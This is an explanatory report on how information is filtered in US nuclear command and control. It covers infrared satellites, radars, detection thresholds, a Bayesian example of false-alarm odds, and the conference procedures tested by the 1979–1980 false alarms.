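# How information is filtered in nuclear command and control, and what that means for human decisions

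## Who decides on nuclear use and how information reaches them

Nuclear command and control is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons. It covers who may order their use, how that person learns that there is a decision to make, and how an order reaches the crews who would carry it out. In the United States, the source of most of the public record on the subject, only the president can authorize their use. Almost everything a president could know about an incoming attack would come from other people's reports. Those people would also be working from reports, and computers would have sorted the data before any of them looked at it.

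Filtering is used here as a neutral term for any step in which a person or machine selects, combines, summarises or ranks information before passing it on. Examples include software comparing a satellite detection with radar tracks and discarding a false alarm, or a duty officer deciding that a report doesn't justify waking a general.

American doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2) from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC2 is the president's exercise of "authority and direction, through established command lines" over nuclear weapon operations, according to *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters. NC3 adds communications, and is the set of people, procedures, facilities and equipment that carries out that authority. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear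 Command and Control*, calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that NC3 includes 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, spread across the armed services and their commands. That estimate excludes what Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, calls a "staggering" number of ordinary military networks and sensors that feed into the nuclear system or could do so.

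The Pentagon divides the work into five functions:

- Force management is the assignment, training, deployment and upkeep of nuclear forces.
- Planning is the writing and revising of plans for using the weapons.
- Situation monitoring is the collection and assessment of information on friendly and foreign forces and on world events. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, list its inputs as sensor data, field commanders' assessments, classified intelligence and open sources.
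- Decision-making is the review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving the weapons.
- Force direction is carrying the decision out, which includes stopping or disabling weapons as well as launching them.

Cortino and Murphy warn that in a crisis these will blur together. That makes it hard to identify a single moment of decision. An analyst who chose the wording of a monitoring report, or a planner who left out an option two years earlier, has already made part of the decision.

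### Sole authority

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's study of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the written rule to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted the conclusions of a paper called NSC-30. The Pentagon restated the rule to Congress in 2024. The Congressional Research Service explains in a brief that the president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers must follow legal orders and refuse illegal ones, but the Service expects that doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and an amended order than to a refusal.

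General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior officer, wrote in a 2021 memorandum to Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the "chain of command" for a launch. Most officials in the warning system likewise have no vote on whether to launch, but they have a great deal of influence over what the president believes when deciding.

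Harry Truman learned of the atomic bomb project only on becoming president in April 1945. That month he read a memo by General Leslie Groves, the project's director, which assumed the United States would use the bomb and stated that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Truman had no part in selecting the targets, and the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the directive to bomb. Knight-Boyle thinks that being left out was likely a major reason why Truman claimed authority over nuclear use that August. This would mean that sole presidential authority began partly as a reaction to receiving a finished plan. Staffs continued to draft the memos and plans after the power to give the order moved to the White House.

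### The chain from sensor to president

In Senate testimony in 2017, the political scientist Peter Feaver distinguished cases in which the military wakes up the president from cases in which the president wakes up the military. When a president raises nuclear use unprompted, no missile is in the air and officers have time to ask why. Robert Kehler, a former commander of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would first ask his own operations centre what was going on. Planners built the warning system for the other case, in which the military has news to give the president.

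Warning of a missile attack starts with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engines almost as soon as it lifts off. Ground stations process the signal and send the result to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado Springs, which the United States runs jointly with Canada; Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Omaha, which is responsible for the nuclear mission; and the National Military Command Center (NMCC) inside the Pentagon. Large ground radars pick up the missile in mid-flight and help estimate where it came from and where it will land.

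The Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment (ITW/AA) system joins these sources. The Department of Defense divides the system's work into four steps. Surveillance is detecting and reporting events. Correlation is combining those reports with one another and with intelligence. Warning is checking whether the information is valid through automated displays, voice calls to the sensor sites and, ideally, confirmation from two different kinds of sensor. Assessment is judging how likely it is that an attack is in progress.

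A commander's opinion formally enters the process at the assessment stage. For an attack on North America, the assessment combines sensor data with the NORAD commander's judgement of whether the data are valid. The STRATCOM commander validates missile warnings for the rest of the world. The output of this stage is therefore already a short conclusion that an attack is or is not happening, with some degree of confidence.

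From there, officers pass the warning up by conference call. Kehler described a "graduated set of activities that occur from the bottom up", in which officers first try to confirm the warning and then bring in increasingly senior people. The secretary of defense or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs would normally join before the president and ask for the president if they thought it necessary. In a massive surprise attack, the STRATCOM commander or the officer in charge of the NMCC would probably skip those stages. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that the NMCC then contacts the White House Military Office, which finds the president and connects the call. Presumably those already on the line brief each newcomer. If so, the president, who joins last and alone can decide, hears the most processed version.

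Advisers on this emergency conference give the president the details and an assessment, and explain the options. Any of them might be unreachable, and the president may ignore those who can be reached. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the call becomes a formal "nuclear decision conference". The NMCC manages this conference, and an order would go back down through it to the crews. If an attack knocks out the fixed command centres, E-4B aircraft can take over from the NMCC and E-6B aircraft from STRATCOM's operations centre.

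### Launch under attack

Launch under attack means launching missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the attack destroys the missiles. Some writers use "launch on warning" to mean much the same thing. The option exists mainly because of land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which sit in fixed silos. A president who waits for the incoming warheads to land may lose those missiles, but launching sooner means acting on the warning. Harvey (2019) writes in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* that no president "has ever fancied the choice".

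US policy allows launch under attack but does not require it. Harvey, a former Pentagon official, says Barack Obama's 2013 guidance told the Defense Department to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in planning but to keep the ability. According to *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher's explainer for the Council on Foreign Relations, the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on it. The alternative is to "ride out" the attack and respond with the surviving forces. Harvey thinks this is easier than it was in the Cold War, because a larger share of US warheads is now on submarines, which are hard to find in a surprise attack, and because US ICBMs with one warhead each are less attractive targets than ICBMs with three or ten. But in a passage that Knight-Boyle quotes, William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and Tom Collina argue that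 US policy still pushes the president towards launching under attack.

A president who rides out an attack before responding decides later and with stronger evidence. A detonation on American soil would leave no doubt that something had happened, even if the attacker's identity and intentions were still unclear. A decision to launch under attack would rest entirely on reports, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Defenders of the option, whose case the Congressional Research Service summarises, reply that a president and advisers would be unlikely to treat ambiguous warning as evidence of an all-out attack. They may be right, but their argument depends on the ambiguity still being visible when the warning reaches the president and advisers, and people further down the chain determine whether it is.

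### What is happening, and what can be done

The president would need an account of what is happening and a list of possible responses, and would receive both in the conference. The account is minutes old and comes from sensors, intelligence and the commanders' assessments. The options come from a planning process that starts with written presidential guidance, sometimes a predecessor's, and runs through the Pentagon to STRATCOM. The process produces a book of prepared strikes that a military aide keeps near the president.

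The account and the list can also go wrong separately. A false account could lead a president to respond to an attack that isn't happening. Even a president who understands the situation perfectly well could choose a bad response from a poor list because nobody had prepared a better one. But the account and the list aren't independent checks on each other. The STRATCOM commander validates warnings from outside North America and, according to Knight-Boyle, probably also briefs the president on the strikes. A list written for one kind of war also makes some facts seem relevant and others not.

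Harvey lists what a president would have wanted to know in a massive Cold War attack, including where it came from, how big it was, whether to leave Washington, what riding it out would mean, and which of four retaliatory options the advisers recommended. His list for a limited nuclear exchange today runs to well over a dozen questions, including whether the launch was accidental or unauthorised, how the conventional fighting is going, whether there is a non-nuclear response, and how many innocent people a nuclear one would kill. It also includes "How do you know the information you are providing is accurate?", which has no counterpart among the Cold War questions. Harvey compares the older situation to a multiple-choice test and the newer one to an essay. Engineers optimised the inherited system for the older situation and gave it communications links of modest capacity, so the information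 that reaches a president is limited partly by design.

### Why somebody has to filter

Harvey wants much better links for voice, video and data, which could let a president hear from more people. But the satellites watch the whole Earth all the time, producing too much raw data for a president to review. Harvey writes that in any crisis, whether a flu epidemic or a nuclear strike, the White House team must "boil the information down to essentials" and tailor it for the president.

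A president would also be unable to interpret much of the material. Reading an infrared signal or a radar track takes training, and so does understanding the analysis used in planning. Engineers model how a structure would respond to nuclear blasts of different sizes, and the result goes into a Defense Intelligence Agency database as a "vulnerability number". A president could ask what the number implies, but could hardly rework the model. Secrecy makes the information even harder to check. The Pentagon allows only people with the right clearance, training and record of reliability to perform NC3 duties, which keeps out spies but also most of the people who might spot an error. Intelligence agencies often share a finding without revealing how they obtained it.

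The president also has little time. An ICBM takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, and detection, assessment and the conference use up a good part of that before the president has to choose. Shanahan points out that in some scenarios leaders would have days or weeks. The extra time would let the president ask questions, which is valuable, but it would not by itself let the president see the evidence properly. There would still be a large volume of technical and secret information, the same staffs would answer the questions, and more offices could add their own summaries.

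### Other states, and how much anyone outside knows

Other nuclear-armed states face the same problem but organise command differently. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Russia's system as the closest to the American one, with a vast, old network linking hundreds of nodes under a single decision-maker. China runs a much simpler system and has no Cold War hardware to refit, so it can adopt new technology quickly. India and Pakistan place their weapons under collective bodies. India's Nuclear Command Authority has a Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, and an Executive Council that supports it. Pakistan's National Command Authority, also led by the prime minister, has a Strategic Plans Division, which the paper describes as both the actual and the legal authority on nuclear matters. Both countries keep their command hubs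 close to the political centre, with less infrastructure around them, which raises concern about single points of failure. A shorter chain might lose less information on the way up and also give people fewer chances to catch a mistake, but too little is public for outsiders to test this.

The American evidence is better but still thin. Saltini and colleagues say that much of NC3 remains classified and that they inferred the functions of several subsystems from open literature. Knight-Boyle's account of the conference relies on interviews with Kehler and Weaver, two former insiders who describe how the process is meant to run. Published accounts disagree even on simple points. Some people with experience of the system say the first notice could be a call to the president's mobile phone, while Kehler and Weaver describe a formal procedure. Cortino and Murphy write that one of the four E-4B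 command aircraft is always in the air, but the Department of Defense says only that one is always ready to take off within minutes. Given such disagreements, any account of what an officer would tell a president in the first minutes of a warning deserves much less confidence.

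## How sensors and computers turn signals into a warning

Filtering starts in orbit. For decades the United States relied on its Defense Support Program (DSP) infrared satellites, which date from the early 1970s. Newer Space Based Infrared System satellites have since taken over most of their work, according to *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 1)*. The older design is easier to follow step by step from public sources.

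### From infrared light to a detection

A DSP satellite spins once every ten seconds, sweeping a row of about 6,000 detectors across the visible face of the Earth. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that each detector measures infrared light from a patch roughly a kilometre across, and only in narrow bands of wavelength. Engineers chose bands that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb, accepting later detection in exchange for fewer false signals. Sunlight reflecting off the sea or low cloud has to cross the lower atmosphere twice, so much less of it reaches the satellite. The same air also blocks the heat of a missile that has just taken off, so DSP can detect a missile only once it has climbed to between 10 and 15 km, which takes most ICBMs about a minute.

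Electronics on board then remove whatever varies slowly across the scene and keep what varies quickly, such as a small bright point. The satellite compares what is left with a preset threshold and transmits only the signals that exceed it. Forden and colleagues write that the detailed record of the background is "essentially thrown away", so an American analyst presumably could not go back and examine a signal that fell just below the threshold. Russia's designers apparently chose to do nearly all the processing on the ground, which lets them build up a long record of natural backgrounds and use it to improve their filters.

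On the ground, software compares the brightness of each patch with its brightness ten seconds earlier and ten seconds later. A missile will usually have moved into another patch in that time, but most natural sources will have barely moved, so the software drops them. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, says the system also compares the remaining sources with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet missiles. This helps to rule out fires and other hot things that don't burn like a known missile, though it presumably works less well on a missile that nobody has yet seen fly.

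*Background adaptive target detection and tracking with multiple observation and processing stages*, a US patent for tracking objects with an electro-optical sensor, lists other common steps. Software rejects isolated spikes in the data, corrects for detectors that respond unevenly, subtracts an estimate of the background, and applies a "matched filter", which picks out signals of the shape a target would produce. It then sets the threshold to keep the false-alarm rate constant. A busy background requires a higher threshold, so the same missile is harder to detect over bright, broken cloud than over open sea. People further along the chain either receive a detection or receive nothing, and they would not normally know where the threshold was set.

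### From radar echoes to a predicted impact

Radars pick up the missile some minutes after the satellites do. The large warning radars on the American coasts are called PAVE PAWS, and bigger versions in Greenland and Britain belong to the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). Both types steer their beams electronically and can cover the sky from 3 to 85 degrees above the horizon. According to Mostly Missile Defense's *Space Surveillance Sensors* (2012), each face of a PAVE PAWS radar normally searches only a band between 3 and 10 degrees. Engineers call this band a fence, because a missile rising over the horizon has to cross it.

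The radar also has limited power. A PAVE PAWS face normally transmits 18% of the time, with 11% for the fence and 7% for tracking objects that have crossed it. If one face has many objects to track, it can transmit up to 25% of the time, but the other face must then drop to 11%, which is only enough for its fence. A large attack from one direction would therefore reduce what the radar could measure in the other.

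Satellites and debris cross the fence too, so the radar's computers have to work out what each object is and where it is going. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) describes radars that run a "correlation check" on each target and then, for missiles, compute where they would land. This sorting can fail even when the radar has measured a real object. Hart and Goldwater report that in October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo picked up a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a launch and an impact.

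A PAVE PAWS report gives the type of object, the launch time, the predicted time and place of impact, the name of the radar site, and the operator's confidence that the report is valid. Going by this description, a command post receives a calculated result and the operator's opinion of it, but not the radar echoes its staff would need to redo the calculation.

### Setting the threshold

Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms from noise, but it also makes weak or distant targets less likely to be detected. Engineers had to quantify this tradeoff in the early 1950s, when they designed the Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line, a chain of Arctic radars meant to detect Soviet bombers.

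*Distant Early Warning Line Radars* (Naka and Ward, 2000) describes the development of the line's radar alarm, which Naka was assigned to design. An ordinary radar station of the time needed several hundred people, but the planners wanted about ten, who would also have other work to do. Tests of radar operators had given the engineers little faith in people watching for something that almost never came, so they built an automatic alarm. Current from the radar receiver moved a needle across a meter, and when the needle touched a second one set at the threshold, the contact rang a bell.

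On each turn of the antenna, the circuit checked six narrow bands of distance in each of 100 directions. It ignored echoes from between the bands because the engineers reasoned that an approaching bomber would have to fly through the bands. At two turns a minute, the circuit made 1,728,000 decisions a day. The engineers wanted one false alarm a day, so each decision could have only about a 6 in 10 million chance of causing one. To also have a 90% chance of detecting an aircraft on a single scan, they needed an echo about 20 times as strong as the noise. A B-29 bomber produced an echo that strong at about 70 nautical miles. Repeated scans raised the chance of detecting it to 99% or better.

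The right alarm threshold depended on who was available to check the result. Air-defence radars of the same period produced a false alarm about every ten seconds, but this caused little concern because their operators could wait for the next sweep to see whether the blip was still there.

Naka's calculation covered only random electrical noise in the receiver, but real false alarms often had other causes. At a test site in Illinois, the radar shared a power supply with the heating and ventilation compressors, which set off the alarm when they started up. In the Arctic, birds and bush pilots kept triggering companion radars designed partly to reject birds, and the Air Force phased those radars out after a few years. Crews also switched off the automatic alarms on the main search radars. Naka and Ward think this was most likely because operators had trouble tuning them. A false-alarm rate calculated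 from noise alone is therefore best read as a minimum.

The main source of false signals for infrared satellites is sunlight reflected off high cloud. Lawrie and Lomheim (2001), in *Advanced Electro-optical Space-Based Systems for Missile Surveillance*, simulated a hypothetical satellite sensor for detecting shorter-range missiles against a difficult cloud scene. The probability that background alone exceeded a given threshold was 1 in 10,000 when each detector covered 1.8 km of ground, and 1 in 10 when each covered 3.6 km. The finer sensor needs many more detectors and a larger telescope, which makes it heavier and more expensive to launch. Lawrie and Lomheim add that the capacity of the link to the ground also limits how many false signals a designer can accept. A satellite's weight and radio bandwidth therefore affect which signals people on the ground can consider.

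Designers can also require repeated detections before the system issues a report. In the same simulation, a sensor with a 95% chance of registering a missile on one look had a 99% chance of registering it on at least three looks out of four. This rule would also remove almost all false detections if they were random, but Lawrie and Lomheim warn that clutter from clouds is usually far from random, and a bright cloud edge may still be there on the next look. Each extra look also takes two seconds for this sensor and ten for DSP.

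Hart and Goldwater describe detecting every launch without flooding the system with irrelevant information as "a continuing problem". The designers leaned towards sensitivity and left people to deal with the excess. In 1979, officers held 1,544 routine conferences, a little over four a day, about events other than threatening or ambiguous launches. They held 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. Some of the routine conferences concerned changes to the sensors. Even so, someone evaluating a detection would probably have been looking at something harmless nearly every time.

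### Dual phenomenology

Dual phenomenology is the rule that two kinds of sensor, working on different physical principles, should confirm an attack. Sunlit cloud can look like a missile engine to an infrared detector, but it won't produce a radar track of a missile heading for the United States. In October 1960, the new BMEWS radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon, which led to a false report of a missile attack. An infrared warning satellite would have detected no launches, but none was in service then.

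Having two kinds of sensor also guards against missing an attack. An article in The Space Review describes a Soviet design for sending a warhead along a low orbit so that it could arrive over the South Pole, a direction American radars didn't cover. Satellites could detect the launch whatever direction the weapon took afterwards. But strictly requiring both kinds of sensor to agree before anyone acts would weaken this protection, since an attack that only one of them detected would go unconfirmed.

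Accounts differ on how strictly the American system requires confirmation from a second sensor. According to Saltini and colleagues, it triggers an alert only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected a potential threat. Hart and Goldwater describe satellites alone starting the evaluation, with radar data following minutes later. *Defensive Watch* may reconcile these accounts. It reports that no "significant action" follows until a second source confirms the satellite data, except in cases of "early, substantial single-source evidence". So one sensor is probably enough to start discussions, while more serious steps normally require two. The exception would matter most for missiles launched from submarines close to the coast, which might leave little time between confirmation and impact.

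Two kinds of sensor can also both correctly detect a missile launch that is not part of an attack. DSP satellites had detected 1,014 missile launches by the end of June 1973, according to The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 2)*, and none was a nuclear attack. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the projected path of one was unusual enough for American officers to convene a more senior conference. Better sensors would not have helped much, because the missiles were real and the uncertainty was about their purpose.

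Dual phenomenology also does not help if something goes wrong after the data from the two sensors have been combined. In 1980, satellites and PAVE PAWS fed their data directly to all four main command posts, but data from the other warning radars went only to NORAD, which analysed them and sent out the results. A command post that relied on NORAD for all its warning information therefore received data from two kinds of sensor through a single set of computers. The false alerts of November 1979 and June 1980 arose in NORAD's computer and communications equipment, not in the sensors.

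### A worked example with invented numbers

The probability that an alarm means a real attack depends on both the sensor's accuracy and how likely an attack was before the alarm, which statisticians call the prior, or base rate. The numbers below are invented to show how the two combine.

Suppose the chance of an attack in a given hour is 1 in 10 million. Each of two sensors detects a real attack with probability 0.99. In an hour without an attack, each raises a false alarm with probability 1 in 10,000, or roughly once every 14 months. An alarm is then 0.99 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,900 times as probable if an attack is real as if it isn't. This number is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after the alarm are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

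(1 ÷ 10,000,000) × 9,900 ≈ 0.001

So when an excellent sensor raises one alarm, the chance of an attack is about 0.1%. In 10 billion such hours there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them but also raise about a million false alarms. An officer who hears an alarm can't tell from it alone whether it is real, and false alarms are about a thousand times more common than real ones.

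If both sensors raise an alarm and their errors are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply:

9,900 × 9,900 ≈ 98 million

If both sensors raise an alarm, the odds of an attack rise to about 9.8 to 1, a probability of about 91%. In the 10 billion hours, both sensors would detect 980 of the attacks, and both would give a false alarm in the same hour only about 100 times. This is the arithmetic behind dual phenomenology. If only one sensor raises an alarm, and the other should have detected the attack by now, the probability falls from 0.1% to about 1 in 100,000.

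Now suppose a shared fault, perhaps in a computer that handles both signals, also sets off both alarms with probability 1 in 100,000 in any hour, or about once in eleven years. That is a tenth as often as each sensor alone gives a false alarm, but 1,000 times as often as both give independent false alarms in the same hour. The 10 billion hours now contain about 100,000 false double alarms and the same 980 real ones. The likelihood ratio of a double alarm drops from 98 million to about 98,000, and the chance of attack after a double alarm drops from 91% to about 1%.

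In a severe crisis, an attack may be much more likely even before the sensors detect anything. The right-hand column below uses a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 for the hour and the same sensor performance.

| What the display shows | Ordinary hour (prior 1 in 10 million) | Crisis hour (prior 1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | about 0.1% | about 50% |
| Two alarms, independent sensors | about 91% | about 99.99% |
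| Two alarms, with the possible shared fault | about 1% | about 91% |

In the bottom row, two officers could see the same pair of alarms, one on a quiet day and the other during a war scare, and reasonably put the chance of a real attack at 1% and 91%, respectively. The difference comes from their priors, meaning how likely they thought an attack was before the alarms. The sensors can't supply a prior, because heat and radar echoes carry no information about whether two governments are on the brink of war. People have to estimate it from intelligence, the news, or their own assumptions, and they may do so without noticing.

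Nobody has a good way to measure the prior either. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, which applies this method to the American warning system, cautions that the evidence for such probabilities may be so thin that the figures are "fuzzy". In the shared-fault case, if the true prior in an ordinary hour were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10 million, two alarms would imply about a 9% probability of attack. If it were 1 in 100 million, they would imply about 0.1%. The rate of shared faults is also hard to know, since engineers tend to fix the ones they have found. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, an analysis of when an analyst should alert a decision-maker, treats both the prior and whether signals are independent or correlated as inputs to the decision.

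The crisis column is probably too simple as well, because it doesn't allow for more frequent false alarms in a crisis, when both sides might be moving forces, testing missiles or jamming each other's equipment. In that case the prior would rise and the likelihood ratio would fall, and it isn't obvious by how much.

Changing the threshold also changes the likelihood ratio. Suppose engineers made each of the invented sensors more sensitive, so that it caught 99.9% of attacks instead of 99% but gave a false alarm in one hour out of every 100. It would miss a tenth as many attacks, but its likelihood ratio would fall from 9,900 to about 100. Each alarm would then be about a hundredth as strong as evidence of an attack, and an officer who didn't know about the change would overestimate that evidence.

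A stated level of certainty can mislead in a similar way. Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the radar signals from Greenland in 1960 indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty. If that figure meant only that the echoes came from a real object, it may have been about right, because they came from the Moon. To calculate the probability of a nuclear attack, the system would also have needed a prior, an estimate of how likely an attack was before the signals arrived, which the radar could not provide.

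### What was automatic before machine learning

Engineers had automated most of these steps decades before modern machine learning. The DEW Line's meter applied a threshold in the 1950s, and DSP satellites later combined filtering and thresholds on board. NORAD began to link its warning systems into a single computer-based network in 1972, according to the National Security Archive. By 1985, sensors sent launch data to NORAD automatically, and radars ran their own correlation checks and predicted impact points.

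In the current ITW/AA system, according to Saltini and colleagues, algorithms correlate the sensor data, and preset thresholds determine which events generate an alert. When sensors detect a launch, software calculates each weapon's trajectory, its likely target and the time left before it lands. The proposed use of machine learning to merge sensor data would therefore add to a process that already relies heavily on computers.

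The older methods mostly apply rules that engineers wrote in advance. For example, they check whether a signal exceeds a threshold, or calculate a predicted impact point from a measured path and the laws of motion. An investigator who has the data and the settings can usually work out why the system raised an alarm, though this is harder for stages where the system keeps no data. Even a rule that people can explain may work badly for an event its designers didn't imagine.

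People still choose the rules, but long before any alarm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (2007) required the commanders of STRATCOM and the US element of NORAD to review and approve any new or modified hardware or software in the ITW/AA system. STRATCOM also had to certify each change and run an end-to-end test of the system every year. These controls make careless changes to a filter less likely, but they can't ensure that the officer on duty knows what the filter removes. In the procedure that *Defensive Watch* describes, that officer has to tell the other command posts quickly whether the launch is a threat.

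## How officers turn a warning into an assessment of attack

In the late Cold War, American officers turned warnings into assessments through a series of conference calls, bringing in increasingly senior people as the threat looked more serious. Four command posts took part: NORAD, the NMCC, the NMCC's alternate at Fort Ritchie, Maryland, and the Nebraska post of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and ICBMs. Several false alarms in 1979 and 1980 tested these calls, and declassified memos record much of what people at each post saw and did.

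### The three conferences

Duty officers held a missile display conference whenever they saw signs of a threat or ambiguous data, so that they could compare their displays and try to work out whether the detection was real. Hart and Goldwater write that the conference ended when NORAD's commander judged that all the available data showed either a threat to North America or no threat.

If the commander thought a threat was possible, the next step was a threat assessment conference, which included more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They had to determine the nature of the threat and order early steps to help forces survive an attack, such as preparing aircraft to leave their bases. In November 1979 and June 1980, the senior duty officer at the NMCC convened this conference. NORAD's main contribution was a statement of its confidence. Under White House procedures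 from February 1977, "medium" or "high" confidence would immediately turn the call into a missile attack conference.

A missile attack conference would bring in all the senior officials, including the president. Even at this level the president would not have joined automatically. Under the same procedures, the White House would connect him when the most senior person on the call asked for him. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference when Hart and Goldwater reported in October 1980. Their counts show how rarely officers went beyond the lowest level:

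| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Routine conferences rose to about twelve a day in 1980, nearly three times the 1979 rate. Hart and Goldwater do not explain the increase. Over the 18 months, officers held 147 display conferences about possible threats and four threat assessment conferences.

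The White House learned of very few of these events. William Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the White House switchboard alerted him at "the lowest warning level" two or three times a year. The lowest level for the White House was the threat assessment conference, so his office would not normally have heard about the display conferences.

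Odom (1978) noted in *Daily Report Item* that there had been three threat assessment conferences in 1978 by 21 June. The third lasted seven minutes and ended when NORAD found a computer error at PARCS, a large warning radar. Odom thought an attack had been very unlikely from the start, because PARCS was one of the last sensors that would detect incoming missiles, and the sensors that would have detected them earlier had reported nothing.

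### What "high confidence" meant

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the NMCC put Odom on a threat assessment conference about the Mount Hebo radar in Oregon. The radar had indicated with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land about 150 nautical miles off the coast. Odom listened to NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

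Odom wrote that, under the rules, the NMCC's duty officer should have started another kind of call, a "NUCFLASH" conference. This would have brought in Brzezinski, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown and General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The duty officer considered it but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

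By "high confidence," NORAD could have meant that the radar and computers were working, that the radar had tracked a real object, or that the object was a missile aimed at the United States. Odom recalled that a few weeks earlier PARCS had also reported a track with high confidence. The track was accurate, but the object was a space object falling out of orbit. A listener in the White House who took "high confidence" to mean that an attack was probably under way would have been badly misled.

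Nobody knew at first what had caused the October alarm. Two days later, Odom (1979) reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that a decaying Soviet space object now looked less likely, partly because the software should have been able to tell such objects from missiles. A year later, Hart and Goldwater attributed the alarm to a falling rocket body. The duty officer had correctly concluded, without knowing what the radar had detected, that there was no attack.

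Odom was glad that the switchboard could have connected Brzezinski and Carter at once. He added that they would have had only uncertain data, on which nobody could have decided with confidence. This is a good argument for keeping a president off the line while officers check a warning, provided that enough time remains to bring the president in if the warning proves real.

### The test scenario of 9 November 1979

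On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack used for testing got into NORAD's live warning display. The system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Harold Brown described what happened next in a memo to Carter, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

NORAD's operations staff could not immediately tell that the attack was spurious and began the procedures for a mass missile raid. The NMCC's deputy director for operations convened a threat assessment conference. But SAC and the NMCC also received data directly from some of the sensors, and officials there noticed within a minute that some details didn't fit a real attack. NORAD staff began to notice inconsistencies at about the same time. The warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles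 on their way, but working radars had detected none. Brown wrote that the conference ruled the attack spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm, so nobody called a missile attack conference.

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters had already taken off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war, had also taken off without the president or the secretary of defense on board.

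Accounts conflict on whether nuclear forces also went on alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered US nuclear forces to a higher alert. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes missile crews on heightened alert and bomber crews going to their planes, and Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown gave his account much closer to the event and could question the commands involved, though he had reason to reassure the president. The later writers may have mixed in details from June 1980, when bomber crews started their engines.

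It is also unclear what NORAD concluded. In a headline to a collection of declassified records, the National Security Archive states that NORAD concluded "attack was underway" eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. By Brown's timing, the conference had dismissed the alarm at least two minutes earlier. In December 1979, NORAD officers told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false.

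These accounts may describe different people, since an officer reading from NORAD's display could have reported an attack while others on the call already doubted it. The six and eight minutes may also be counted from different starting points. The officers who briefed Hart had a reason to stress their early doubts, because he had asked why nobody had told the president or the secretary of defense. If NORAD did briefly state that an attack was under way, the staff responsible for the assessment got it wrong, and officers elsewhere with direct sensor data probably helped correct them. This would make the episode more worrying than Brown's account suggests, but it would also strengthen the case for sending sensor data to several command posts.

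According to the National Security Archive, the simulated attack came from software that NORAD was using to test its computers, and it moved "inexplicably" into the live display. The Archive calls newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong training tape a distortion. After four months of tests, Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander, reported that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but didn't get the money.

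### The Kuril Islands launches of March 1980

American sensors detected the Soviet training launches near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, on the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time. Launches from there were not unusual. Early in a missile's flight, computers can estimate only a range of places where it might land, called a threat fan. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that one fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

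SAC changed its readiness at 9.30 p.m. At 9.32, the NMCC convened a threat assessment conference and the president's airborne command post began to roll. Odom joined the call within a minute. The conference ended after five minutes, once officers had established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

Odom's note to Brzezinski reported two missile tracks, while Hart and Goldwater count four missiles. Odom may have heard only about the missiles that mattered to the conference, but his note was still incomplete, and it did not mention that the launches were part of an exercise. He thought the duty officers might have managed without the conference, but he had heard enough on the line to consider it prudent.

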